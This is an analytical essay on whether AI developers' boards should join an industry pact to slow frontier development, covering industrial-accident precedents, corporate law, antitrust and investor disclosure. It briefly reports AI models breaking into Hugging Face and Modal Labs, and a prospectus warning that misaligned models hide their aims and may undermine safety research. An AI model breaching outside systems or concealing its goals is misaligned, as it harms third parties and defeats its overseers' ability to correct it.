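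After one company's accident, regulators also tend to tighten the rules for the whole industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a few years regulators had tightened safety rules and delayed certifying newly completed plants, and utilities had cancelled several proposed ones, according to *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983). In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required plants across the United States to report their releases of toxic chemicals.

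Capital and insurance can also become more expensive. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) describes research showing that after Three Mile Island, investors demanded a higher return on the bonds of all electric utilities, including those without reactors, though the increase was much larger for utilities with them. American nuclear operators also insure one another by law. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every other reactor owner has to contribute. Congress raised the total limit from $665 million to about $7 billion after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, even though that reactor was in the Soviet Union.

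AI companies have no such scheme. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

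A large enough accident would also harm the other companies directly. If a rival's AI agents took over much of the internet, as Amodei fears, every developer that sells access online would lose sales, no matter how careful it had been.

Some invented numbers show how little a company can do about this alone. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance a year of an accident that damages the whole industry:

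- Chance of at least one such accident: 9.6%
- If one company makes itself perfectly safe: 7.8%
- If all five halve their own risk: 4.9%
- If four halve their risk and one does not: 5.9%

A company gains more from halving everyone's risk than from eliminating its own. But it gets most of that benefit even if it stays out while the other four halve their risk.

### Share prices after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

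Share prices give a rough measure of how much investors expect one company's accident to cost others. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) studied chemical companies listed on the New York and American stock exchanges. It divided them into Union Carbide, companies that used similar chemicals, and the rest of the industry. The table shows cumulative returns, adjusted for overall market movements, starting two trading days before the news appeared in American newspapers.

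| Trading days after the news | Union Carbide | Companies using similar chemicals | Other chemical companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −26.4% | −1.8% | −1.5% |
| 10 | −31.9% | −2.7% | −1.7% |
| 20 | −25.7% | +1.1% | +0.2% |

The other companies' early losses were small, barely distinguishable from chance, and gone within a month. Investors seem to have decided quickly that Bhopal was mostly Union Carbide's problem. The study ended long before Congress acted, so it can't show what the new reporting rules eventually cost.

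Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, report that companies that had told investors more about their environmental risks before the leak lost less market value. They think investors took fuller disclosure as a sign that a company was managing its exposure to future regulation. But well-run companies may also disclose more, so a careless company might not protect its share price by publishing a longer report.

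Three Mile Island did more lasting damage. Aktar reports that Bowen and colleagues studied 83 electric utilities and found an average loss of 4% over five weeks. Utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6%, and those with reactors from the company that built Three Mile Island lost 6.9%. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* later questioned their statistical method.

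Aktar found that 88 utilities lost about 1% on average over the four trading days after the accident. Each extra ten percentage points of nuclear capacity lowered a utility's return by about half a point, and a history of trouble with the nuclear regulator lowered it by another 2.6 points. A utility with 40% nuclear capacity and a history of such trouble would therefore do about 4.6 points worse than one with neither. Utilities with plants near large populations also seem to have lost more, though the evidence is weaker.

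After Chernobyl, 99 American utilities lost 2.1% of their share value on average over about three days. Those already in trouble with the regulator lost 5.6%, while those without nuclear plans lost almost nothing. American reactors used a different and safer design, but this did not protect their owners' shares. An accident at a Chinese AI laboratory might hurt American developers in the same way.

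These were exceptional disasters. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005, and found that even the companies responsible lost only 1.3% of their market value on average over two days. Rivals sometimes gain from an accident, because customers leave the company at fault.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so they resemble the utilities that depended most on nuclear power. If investors treat AI as they treated nuclear power, these two companies have the most to lose from another company's accident, and a poor safety record would increase the loss.

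### After the Hugging Face incident

The closest AI equivalent is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They also reached a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The company at fault therefore lost training time immediately, while its rivals could continue.

Share prices are of little use for measuring the effect on those rivals, because Anthropic was still private and the others had large businesses outside AI. Judging by Ramp's spending data, customers did not appear to leave in large numbers.

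The effect on regulation is easier to see, but Anthropic cannot blame all of it on OpenAI, because the FTC and the European Commission questioned both companies about safety incidents and Anthropic had incidents of its own. The breach did prompt people to look for more. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund, OpenAI discovered the breach only days later, and several developers then investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. One company's accident can reveal problems at others that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

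### How two industries responded

Chemical companies and nuclear utilities both set up bodies to regulate themselves, with very different results. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three problems that any such body faces. Careless companies may join to benefit from the others' reputation, members may stop making an effort once they have joined, and outsiders may benefit without contributing.

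**Responsible Care** began in the United States in the late 1980s. Members of the chemical manufacturers' trade association promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution. At first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association had no real penalties for those that didn't.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' and non-members' plants from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies with worse records were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the programme cost members little and had no means of enforcement.

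Later research is more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. After adjusting statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join, it found that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But the same researchers also studied accidents, in work presented as *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and their published results showed that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds.

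One possible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and hurts the company that has it, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. An AI pact might similarly do more to prevent visible accidents than to stop members from quietly developing AI too fast.

From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. The auditors certified management systems rather than emissions, and a company with good paperwork can still run a plant that pollutes heavily. The audits that the White House accord requires could have the same weakness if they check only whether a company has safety procedures.

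**The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations** worked much better. Utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute shares the grades with the members' chief executives, which puts peer pressure on weak performers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

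Peer pressure still needed a regulator behind it. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the plant's owner a scathing letter, which helped push out the owner's two most senior executives. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply over the following decades, but nobody can say exactly how much of this was due to the institute, because the regulator had also become stricter.

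| Condition | Responsible Care at first | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | No | Yes | Promised, mostly not started |
| Penalty for weak performers | Almost none | Peer pressure and higher premiums | None in the White House accord |
| Regulator that can stop unsafe work | Not for breaking the codes | Yes | In the EU, and by improvised means in the US |
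| Members compete for customers | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| One accident threatens everyone | To some extent | Yes | Probably |

AI companies, like nuclear utilities, fear that one company's accident would hurt them all, and there are even fewer of them to organise. The most important difference is competition. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so one could show a neighbour how to run a reactor without losing customers or worrying much about antitrust law, whereas AI developers would be helping companies that want to take their business.

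Nuclear inspectors could also judge a plant against long experience of running reactors well, while AI evaluators are still working out what to test. A pact without inspections and penalties would therefore probably resemble early Responsible Care. If careless developers could use the pact's name, a careful company could be worse off inside it than outside.

### *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*

A board weighing these dangers has to know whose losses count. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, argued that directors should consider the whole economy. Most people who own shares in Meta also own shares in many other companies, so they lose overall if Meta makes an extra dollar by doing two dollars of damage elsewhere. McRitchie concluded that directors' duties to "stockholders" must be duties to people with diversified investments, and that directors must not increase the company's profits at the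 economy's expense.

His complaint relied on leaked research about Instagram's effect on teenage girls and on Meta's decision to promote posts that made Facebook an angrier place. He contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021. He also claimed that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because so much of their wealth was in Meta. If the court had agreed, the directors would have lost the protection of the business judgment rule and had to prove that their decisions were fair.

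The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in April 2024. Laster (2024) held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Delaware's higher court had assumed this for so long that a trial judge could not change it. Laster also doubted that the alternative would work well, because courts would have to decide whether a business decision had harmed the whole economy. McRitchie had suggested a pilot scheme for the most important companies, but Laster had no power to create one.

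Laster accepted that companies can profit by imposing costs on others, as a factory does when it pollutes. The traditional remedies are regulation and taxes. A company can also write a different duty into its charter, so that its directors serve diversified investors.

The case matters here because diversified investors have a strong interest in pacing. Axios puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. In the earlier two-company example, with a 20% chance of ruin, a fund that owned both companies would want both to pace, because its shares would be worth 94.08 if both paced, 80 if both raced and 76 if only one raced. But under the rule in *McRitchie*, each board has to consider its own company, and a company whose rival paces is worth more if it races.

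### Harm that comes back to the company

The ruling does not require directors to ignore harm to outsiders. They may count it when it is likely to return to the company through lawsuits, stricter rules, lost customers or staff who leave. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and prevents a 1% chance of an accident. The accident would cost outsiders $20 billion and the company $2 billion:

- Expected harm to outsiders prevented: 1% × $20 billion = $200 million
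- Expected harm to the company prevented: 1% × $2 billion = $20 million

The precaution is clearly worthwhile for society, but it leaves the company $10 million worse off. If the directors honestly believe the accident would cost the company more than $3 billion, they can conclude that the precaution would pay for itself. Nobody can measure such a loss precisely, so courts would normally accept the directors' estimate. Directors can therefore justify many safety measures, including most pacts, as good for the company in the long run.

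Directors can't say they are giving up shareholders' money purely for the public good. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose directors wanted to protect its culture of community service. The court held that directors of an ordinary company cannot openly pursue a purpose other than its value to shareholders. Directors who join a pact should record how they expect it to benefit the company, even if they also worry about humanity.

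This approach works least well for the worst disasters. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm costs them nothing as investors. A disaster that does $100 trillion of damage therefore counts no more than one just large enough to bankrupt the company. Shareholders would suffer more from the larger disaster as citizens, but *McRitchie* excludes that harm too.

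### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid part of this problem because they are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors may therefore join a pact that costs shareholders money, if they have weighed that cost against the harm to others.

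The balancing duty is hard to enforce. A director satisfies it with an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue for a failure to balance, so someone harmed by Anthropic's models cannot. The minimum is 2% of the shares in a private company, and the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth in a listed one. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, 2% of the company would be $35 billion, while $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

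*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that scholars doubt whether the law can stop directors of a public benefit corporation from putting profit ahead of the public's interests. Few shareholders are likely to complain that a company was too profitable. Some scholars also consider the form almost redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that takes other people's interests into account. The form is most useful to directors who want to say openly why they are accepting a loss.

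A company can also give up benefit corporation status by a shareholder vote. xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law until it dropped the status in 2024.

### Four developers compared

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard chapter, the trust's special shares were to let it elect three of Anthropic's five directors. This could protect the board from angry investors if it accepted a costly pact. But Anthropic's lawyers say that only the company and large shareholders can sue to enforce the trust, and they would have little reason to sue trustees for allowing profitable risks.

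OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company to reorganise as a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation, subject to conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. The foundation appoints the directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they can act if the foundation neglects its purpose.

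Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are both invited to join a pact that requires a pause after a failed safety test. Anthropic's directors could weigh the lost revenue against the danger and reasonably decline. If OpenAI's directors declined because a pause would cost too much, they might break the conditions, since whether to pause after a failed safety test is plainly a safety question. They could still decline because the test was poor or because they thought a careless rival would take the lead. A general limit on the pace of development is harder to classify, since it affects nearly every commercial decision. The safety committee can stop a release, but it is also unclear whether it can stop a training run.

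Alphabet and Meta have no comparable public duty, so their directors must justify a pact by its value to the company. Their founders' voting control may matter more than the wording of the law. Zuckerberg owned only 13.6% of Meta when the court decided *McRitchie*, but his voting control could let him accept a costly pact without fearing a shareholder revolt, or refuse one that most shareholders wanted.

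| Company | Legal form | What directors weigh in a safety decision | Who has most power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people affected and the public benefit | The trust, by design |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | The mission only | The foundation |
| Alphabet | Ordinary company | The company's value to its shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
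| Meta | Ordinary company | The company's value to its shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg |

None of these structures removes the pressure to make money. The Harvard chapter argues that technology companies that supply computing power and staff who own shares can push a developer towards profit even when ordinary shareholders have little power. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff forced its non-profit board to take Altman back.

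### The suit to stop five developers

People outside a company can't enforce its directors' duties, but they can use other laws. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

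The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law. The non-profits argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. Plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. The non-profits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

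A court seems unlikely to order a complete halt. The groups would have to show that developing a new model is itself unlawful, and a judge may be reluctant to shut down much of an industry while Congress debates how to regulate it. A narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation of models during testing, would be easier to justify.

The case shows how one company's accident can lead to legal action against others. The complaint opens with OpenAI's July breach, and its next four examples all involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, yet the plaintiffs ask the court to stop all five developers. They included Anthropic despite its calls for pacing, and they quote Amodei's warnings as evidence that the company knows the danger.

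The companies now face one lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for failing to stop. Obeying a court order to stop would not be an agreement between rivals. But while the second suit is pending, it gives the companies no antitrust protection if they agree with each other to do part of what it demands.

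## How can a board compare the two choices and show that it did?

Directors can compare joining a pact with declining it by estimating what each choice would cost the company if rivals join and if they don't. They can then bargain over the terms that affect those costs most, and ask whether the company could accept only part of the pact. If they write down their reasons at the time, they can later show a court what they knew.

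### From invitation to vote

When an invitation arrives, the board can ask a small group of directors to examine it over a few weeks. At the companies that signed the White House accord, the new independent board committee is the natural choice. Stan reports that the signatories also set a January date for control standards, so the committee should soon be able to compare a pact's terms with those standards. Until the group reports, executives should avoid public statements that sound like acceptance, and anyone who knows about the talks should stop trading the company's shares.

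| Who briefs the directors | What to ask | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | How often would our current models trigger a pause, and what would we do with the time? | An accident, or a pause that achieves nothing |
| Outside evaluator | Does the test detect the danger, and could a rival cheat on it? | Slowing down while others carry on |
| Competition lawyer | Which terms limit output or reveal commercial plans? | Antitrust claims |
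| Finance chief | Which sales would a delay postpone, and which would we lose for good? | Falling behind |
| Securities lawyer | What have we already told investors? | Misleading statements |
| Heads of sales and policy | Which customers and officials would object? | Lost contracts and political retaliation |

The board should get a detailed answer about how the company would use the time. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If a company's own researchers can't say what they would study during a three-month pause, the pause would cost a lot of money for little extra safety.

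Finance staff also need to list the bills the company would still have to pay during a pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The board of a company with commitments like these should know which payments a pause would postpone.

Directors will find it hardest to estimate whether rivals will join. Asking them directly is risky because exchanging assurances could itself look like an agreement. Directors can rely on rivals' public statements and past behaviour instead. A neutral administrator could also collect signatures in confidence and announce only whether enough companies had signed.

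Executives may have a personal interest in joining or declining. A chief executive who has publicly endorsed pacing would be embarrassed to recommend against it, while one whose bonus depends on launching a model this year has a reason to oppose it. Either one should explain their view, answer questions and then leave the room while the other directors discuss the decision. The directors should also meet alone with the head of safety.

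Amodei is a director of Anthropic and his sister Daniela chairs the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The directors elected by the company's trust, who are to form a majority, would be better placed than either of them to lead a review of a plan that Amodei wrote.

A director's large stake in a rival can be a conflict of interest, but shares in the company itself usually are not, because they give the director the same interest as other shareholders. Since 2025, Delaware has given more protection to a decision involving a conflict if a majority of the disinterested directors know about the conflict and approve the decision. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve the decision for it to get this protection.

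The minutes should record who attended, which documents the directors received and when, what they asked, and why they rejected the alternatives. They should also note any dissent, the conditions attached to the vote and the date of the next review. Lawyers usually keep their advice in a separate part of the minutes, so that the company can withhold it. Shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect board papers, and a Delaware court can order a company without minutes to produce equivalent records, so thin minutes do not keep a decision private.

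An AI company may want to use its own product to take board minutes, but Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) warn in *AI in the Boardroom* that transcription tools can attribute remarks to the wrong director, and that directors may hold back if they know a tool is recording them. They also think an experienced person has to decide what to leave out of the minutes.

### A break-even example

All the figures in this example are invented. One point is 1% of the company's value, and p is the chance that enough rivals join for the pact to work.

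| Choice | Cost if rivals join | Cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 8 | 20 |
| Decline | 12 | 0 |

Signing costs 8 if everyone slows down together, and 20 if the company is stuck slowing down alone. Declining costs 12 if the others go ahead, because the company loses some customers, has no say in the standards and takes more of the blame after an accident. The expected costs are:

- Sign: 8p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 12p
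- Decline: 12p

Signing is cheaper when 20 − 12p is less than 12p, which requires p to be above 20/24, or about 83%, and few boards could be that sure of their rivals.

Now suppose the pact has a participation threshold, so that a failed pact costs only 1, for legal fees and some embarrassment:

- Sign: 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p
- Signing is cheaper when 1 + 7p < 12p, so p must be above 1/5, or 20%

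A pact in force also exposes its members to antitrust claims. If that adds 2 to the cost of signing when rivals join:

- Sign: 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p
- Signing is cheaper when 1 + 9p < 12p, so p must be above 1/3, or about 33%

A board that thinks its rivals are 50% likely to join should therefore refuse the first version on these figures and accept the last. But the answer depends heavily on the cost of being left out, which is also the figure directors know least about. If that cost is D instead of 12, p has to be above 1/(D − 9):

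| Cost of declining if rivals join (D) | Chance of rivals joining needed to sign |
|---|---|
| 15 | 17% |
| 12 | 33% |
| 11 | 50% |
| 10 or less | Signing is never cheaper |

A company might even gain by staying out, as in the earlier two-company example. D would then be negative, and no term in the pact could make signing worthwhile on commercial grounds alone.

### What the sum leaves out

The example treats p as fixed, but a company's own decision can change it. Suppose the pact has a 60% chance of going ahead if the company signs and 20% if it declines. Signing then costs 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and declining costs 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. Declining looks better because the calculation includes no cost for a refusal that stops the pact, even if the pact would have prevented a disaster.

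The directors could add the risk of a disaster that destroys the company, which would then lose all 100 points. Suppose the pact would lower that risk by k percentage points for every company, member or not. Signing makes the pact 40 percentage points more likely, so it saves 0.4k points on average. This exceeds the 4-point difference only if k is above 10.

That is a lot to expect of one agreement, though some people in the industry think the risk is large enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the chance is 25%, the pact would have to remove more than two-fifths of the risk to do better than break even, and if it is 10%, even removing all of the risk would only break even.

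The sum still includes only the value of the company, so the end of humanity appears as a loss of 100 points, the same as an ordinary bankruptcy. Only directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the rest of the harm for its own sake, but any board would be more honest to write a paragraph about catastrophe next to the sum than to invent a number for it.

Legality doesn't belong in the sum either. The 2 points stand for the risk that a court disagrees with careful legal advice. If the lawyers say plainly that the pact is illegal, the board can't join, whatever the sum comes to.

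### Terms to ask for

A participation threshold should name the rivals that count, set a deadline for them to join and say what happens if one leaves. Requiring every rival to join gives the most protection but may prevent the pact from starting. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog, objects that a promise to slow down only if every other frontier laboratory does "is a pledge that never has to be kept". If four rivals are each 80% likely to join, independently, the chance that all four join is 41%, but the chance that at least three join is 82%. A board that wants the pact to happen could accept three, as long as the one left out isn't its closest competitor.

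A narrow scope also lowers the pact's commercial cost and makes it easier to defend under antitrust law. The pact could cover only models that fail a test for named dangers, such as attacking outside systems. But if the scope is too narrow, a member could move the dangerous work into a project the pact doesn't cover.

Whoever runs the pact should own no shares in its members and have funding that no single member can cut off. Directors should ask who appoints the administrator and whether members can overrule a test result. These questions matter even more for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which its founders intend to run without government oversight, according to The Information. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an existing audit framework, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent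 AI companies. Borrowing existing rules would save time, but developers could then be judged by rules they helped to write.

Members need to know what went wrong with a dangerous model and how to fix it, but not one another's prices, customer lists, launch dates or training budgets. The contract should forbid the administrator to share that commercial information. Even from a brief warning that a model has failed its final test, rivals could infer that its launch will be late. The administrator could leave out the developer's name, though in an industry this small the other members might guess it.

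Exit and review dates matter because AI changes quickly, and a trigger that seemed remote in January could apply to every new model by December. A one-year term with a review after six months would let members update the trigger. The company might also ask for the right to leave on 60 days' notice for ordinary reasons, and immediately if a court or regulator finds the pact unlawful.

A government role can reduce the antitrust risk if it follows one of the recognised legal routes. The companies could split the pact in two, starting shared tests and incident reports at once and delaying any limit on pace until Congress or an authorised agency approves it. Officials might want something in return, though, such as a say in which models the company sells.

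Companies may also hope that following official rules will protect them from lawsuits after an accident. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that complying with AI legislation should not by itself shield a company from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. A board shouldn't assume that a future law will give members of a pact that protection.

### Choices between joining and declining

A company could join for evaluations only, much as xAI signed one chapter of the EU's code. Suppose this costs 2 points whatever happens, and halves the cost of being left out of the full pact from 12 to 6. Its expected cost is then 2 + 6p. If rivals are 50% likely to join:

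- Decline: 12 × 0.5 = 6
- Join fully, with the threshold and antitrust risk: 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5
- Join for evaluations only: 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5

On these figures, partial membership is the cheapest choice whenever p is above one third. But if every company reasons this way, they will all share test results and none will slow down. A board that chooses partial membership should say whether it would accept a pace limit later, and on what terms.

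Acting alone is legally the simplest choice. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in November, and didn't need a rival's agreement. Acting alone works better for measures that cost little in sales or that protect the company itself, such as better security, than for a long pause.

A company can also promise to match its rivals' safety efforts, as Anthropic does in its revised scaling policy, according to Fortune (2026). Matching limits how far a company can fall behind, but if every developer only matched the others, none would be the first to do more.

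A company could also prepare for a pact without agreeing to one. When John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), he commented that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. The company could build the logs and secure workspace that an evaluator would need, and draft the terms it would accept. It would then be ready to join quickly after a serious accident, when there might be little time to negotiate.

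### What investors must be told

American securities law requires a company to make certain reports, and it forbids statements that are false or that mislead by leaving something out. The test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. The law doesn't require a company to publish everything investors would like to know.

The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance to investors of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Talks about a pact would raise the same problem. The company can usually decline to comment, but it can't deny that the talks are happening. A 30% chance of a pact that would cut the company's value by 10% is an expected loss of 3%, which many investors would want to know about.

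A listed company that signs an important contract outside its ordinary business must normally report it within four business days. If it signed a binding pact on Monday 11 January 2027, the report would be due on Friday 15 January and would need to cover the main terms, including what triggers a pause. A shared statement without obligations probably wouldn't require such a report.

Warnings about risk have to stay current too. In 2018 Google discovered that a software fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as possible when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A pact member would make the same mistake if it warned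 that a failed evaluation "could" delay its next model when the model had already failed.

The rules are strictest when a company sells new shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can hold the company liable for important errors in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors are liable too unless they show that they investigated reasonably. The charter clauses that protect directors from claims of carelessness under Delaware law don't cover these claims. If a false statement about a pact caused the $81 billion of shares that Anthropic sold in November to fall 10% below the offer price, the claims could reach about $8 billion.

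For statements made at other times, investors usually have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. A chief executive's social media post can count as such a statement. The law protects many honest forecasts if the company adds specific warnings, but this protection doesn't cover a company's first public share offering.

Bafus and colleagues warn public companies against exaggerating what their AI can do. Exaggerating its safety carries a similar danger. For example, a company would mislead investors by saying "Independent experts supervise our training" if those experts saw only finished models.

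The company's statements must also be consistent with each other. A developer defending itself in *Buist* will argue that it never agreed to slow down, and the plaintiffs would cite any investor report that described an agreement as evidence against it. One lawyer should therefore read the court papers, the investor reports and the chief executive's drafts before any of them goes out.

### Anthropic's prospectus

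Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, about six weeks after Amodei's first pacing essay. Mowshowitz reads it as telling investors that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not, but that the rest of pacing had to cover the whole industry. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

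The two positions are compatible, because a limit that also bound rivals would do Anthropic less harm than slowing down alone. But they are harder to reconcile with the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, which Amodei disclosed five weeks after the filing. Those steps are small compared with an industry-wide limit, but Anthropic took them alone. A board could avoid such a mismatch by telling investors that the company may sometimes delay a model for safety even if its rivals don't. Before any share sale, the board should also check whether it has already decided on a delay that buyers would want to know about.

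Anthropic's reliance on AI for research makes pacing expensive, and the company also describes that reliance as a danger. It told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its safety research, Nolan reports. Misaligned models could undermine that work, and they are getting better at hiding their aims. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) adds that the company thinks development could outrun its safety measures. The company also warned of "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", including one its own models did not cause.

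Anthropic said that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The non-profits suing to halt AI development used such statements against it 17 days later.

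Anthropic investors who dislike a pact will find it hard to overturn, because the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A shareholder who objects to the board's view of pacing can do little except sell, which makes clear disclosure more important.

Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or about 28%. Ortutay compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, or at most 15%. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives Anthropic's total as 69,800 words, against 15,600 when Meta went public. Length is a poor measure of candour, because SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to describe, and lawyers can add pages that contain no new information.

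AI takes up a smaller part of Alphabet's warnings because the company sells so much else. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet began telling investors that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might damage its brands and revenue. That warning was reasonable at the time, but if Alphabet joined a pact that could stop a training run, it would need to explain that specific possibility. Investors would not learn from a general remark about AI and ethics that a launch could be months late.

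Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's long list of risks covers harm to the public only where it might become a cost to the company, and wants a separate statement of public risks. A prospectus is meant to cover risks to investors, but Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, and a board could explain its decision about a pact in that report. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Playing down that willingness could matter more in court, because investors who lost money when the company accepted a costly pact would compare its decision with what the prospectus had led them to expect.

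### Does the procedure improve the decision?

A board could follow all of these steps just to justify a decision its chief executive had already made. Courts mostly ask whether directors informed themselves in good faith, so lawyers have a reason to produce extensive records whether or not anyone learns from them. The records of Boeing's safety committee helped the directors in court, but a door plug still came off one of the company's aircraft.

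Some evidence suggests that procedure can help. In 2010 Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published a study of 1,048 major business decisions in the *McKinsey Quarterly*. The quality of the process, such as whether managers discussed uncertainties and heard opposing views, explained about six times as much of the difference in results as the amount of analysis did. But the managers rated their own decisions afterwards, and people may remember a good process more readily when things have gone well. The study also did not examine pacts between rivals.

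The useful steps are those that could change the vote. Each director can write down an estimate of p before hearing anyone else's, which makes the group less likely to defer to the chief executive. The board can pay one adviser to argue against management's recommendation. It can also decide beforehand which facts would reverse its choice, such as a rival's refusal or a failed safety test.

Directors should then use the review date to check their estimates. Suppose they sign in January because they expect a pause to cost $2 billion a month and think there is a 60% chance that three named rivals will join by June. If only one has joined by June, they can ask why they were so optimistic and whether to renegotiate the threshold. If a two-week test pause costs $3 billion, or about $6 billion a month, the finance team's estimate was too low by a factor of three.

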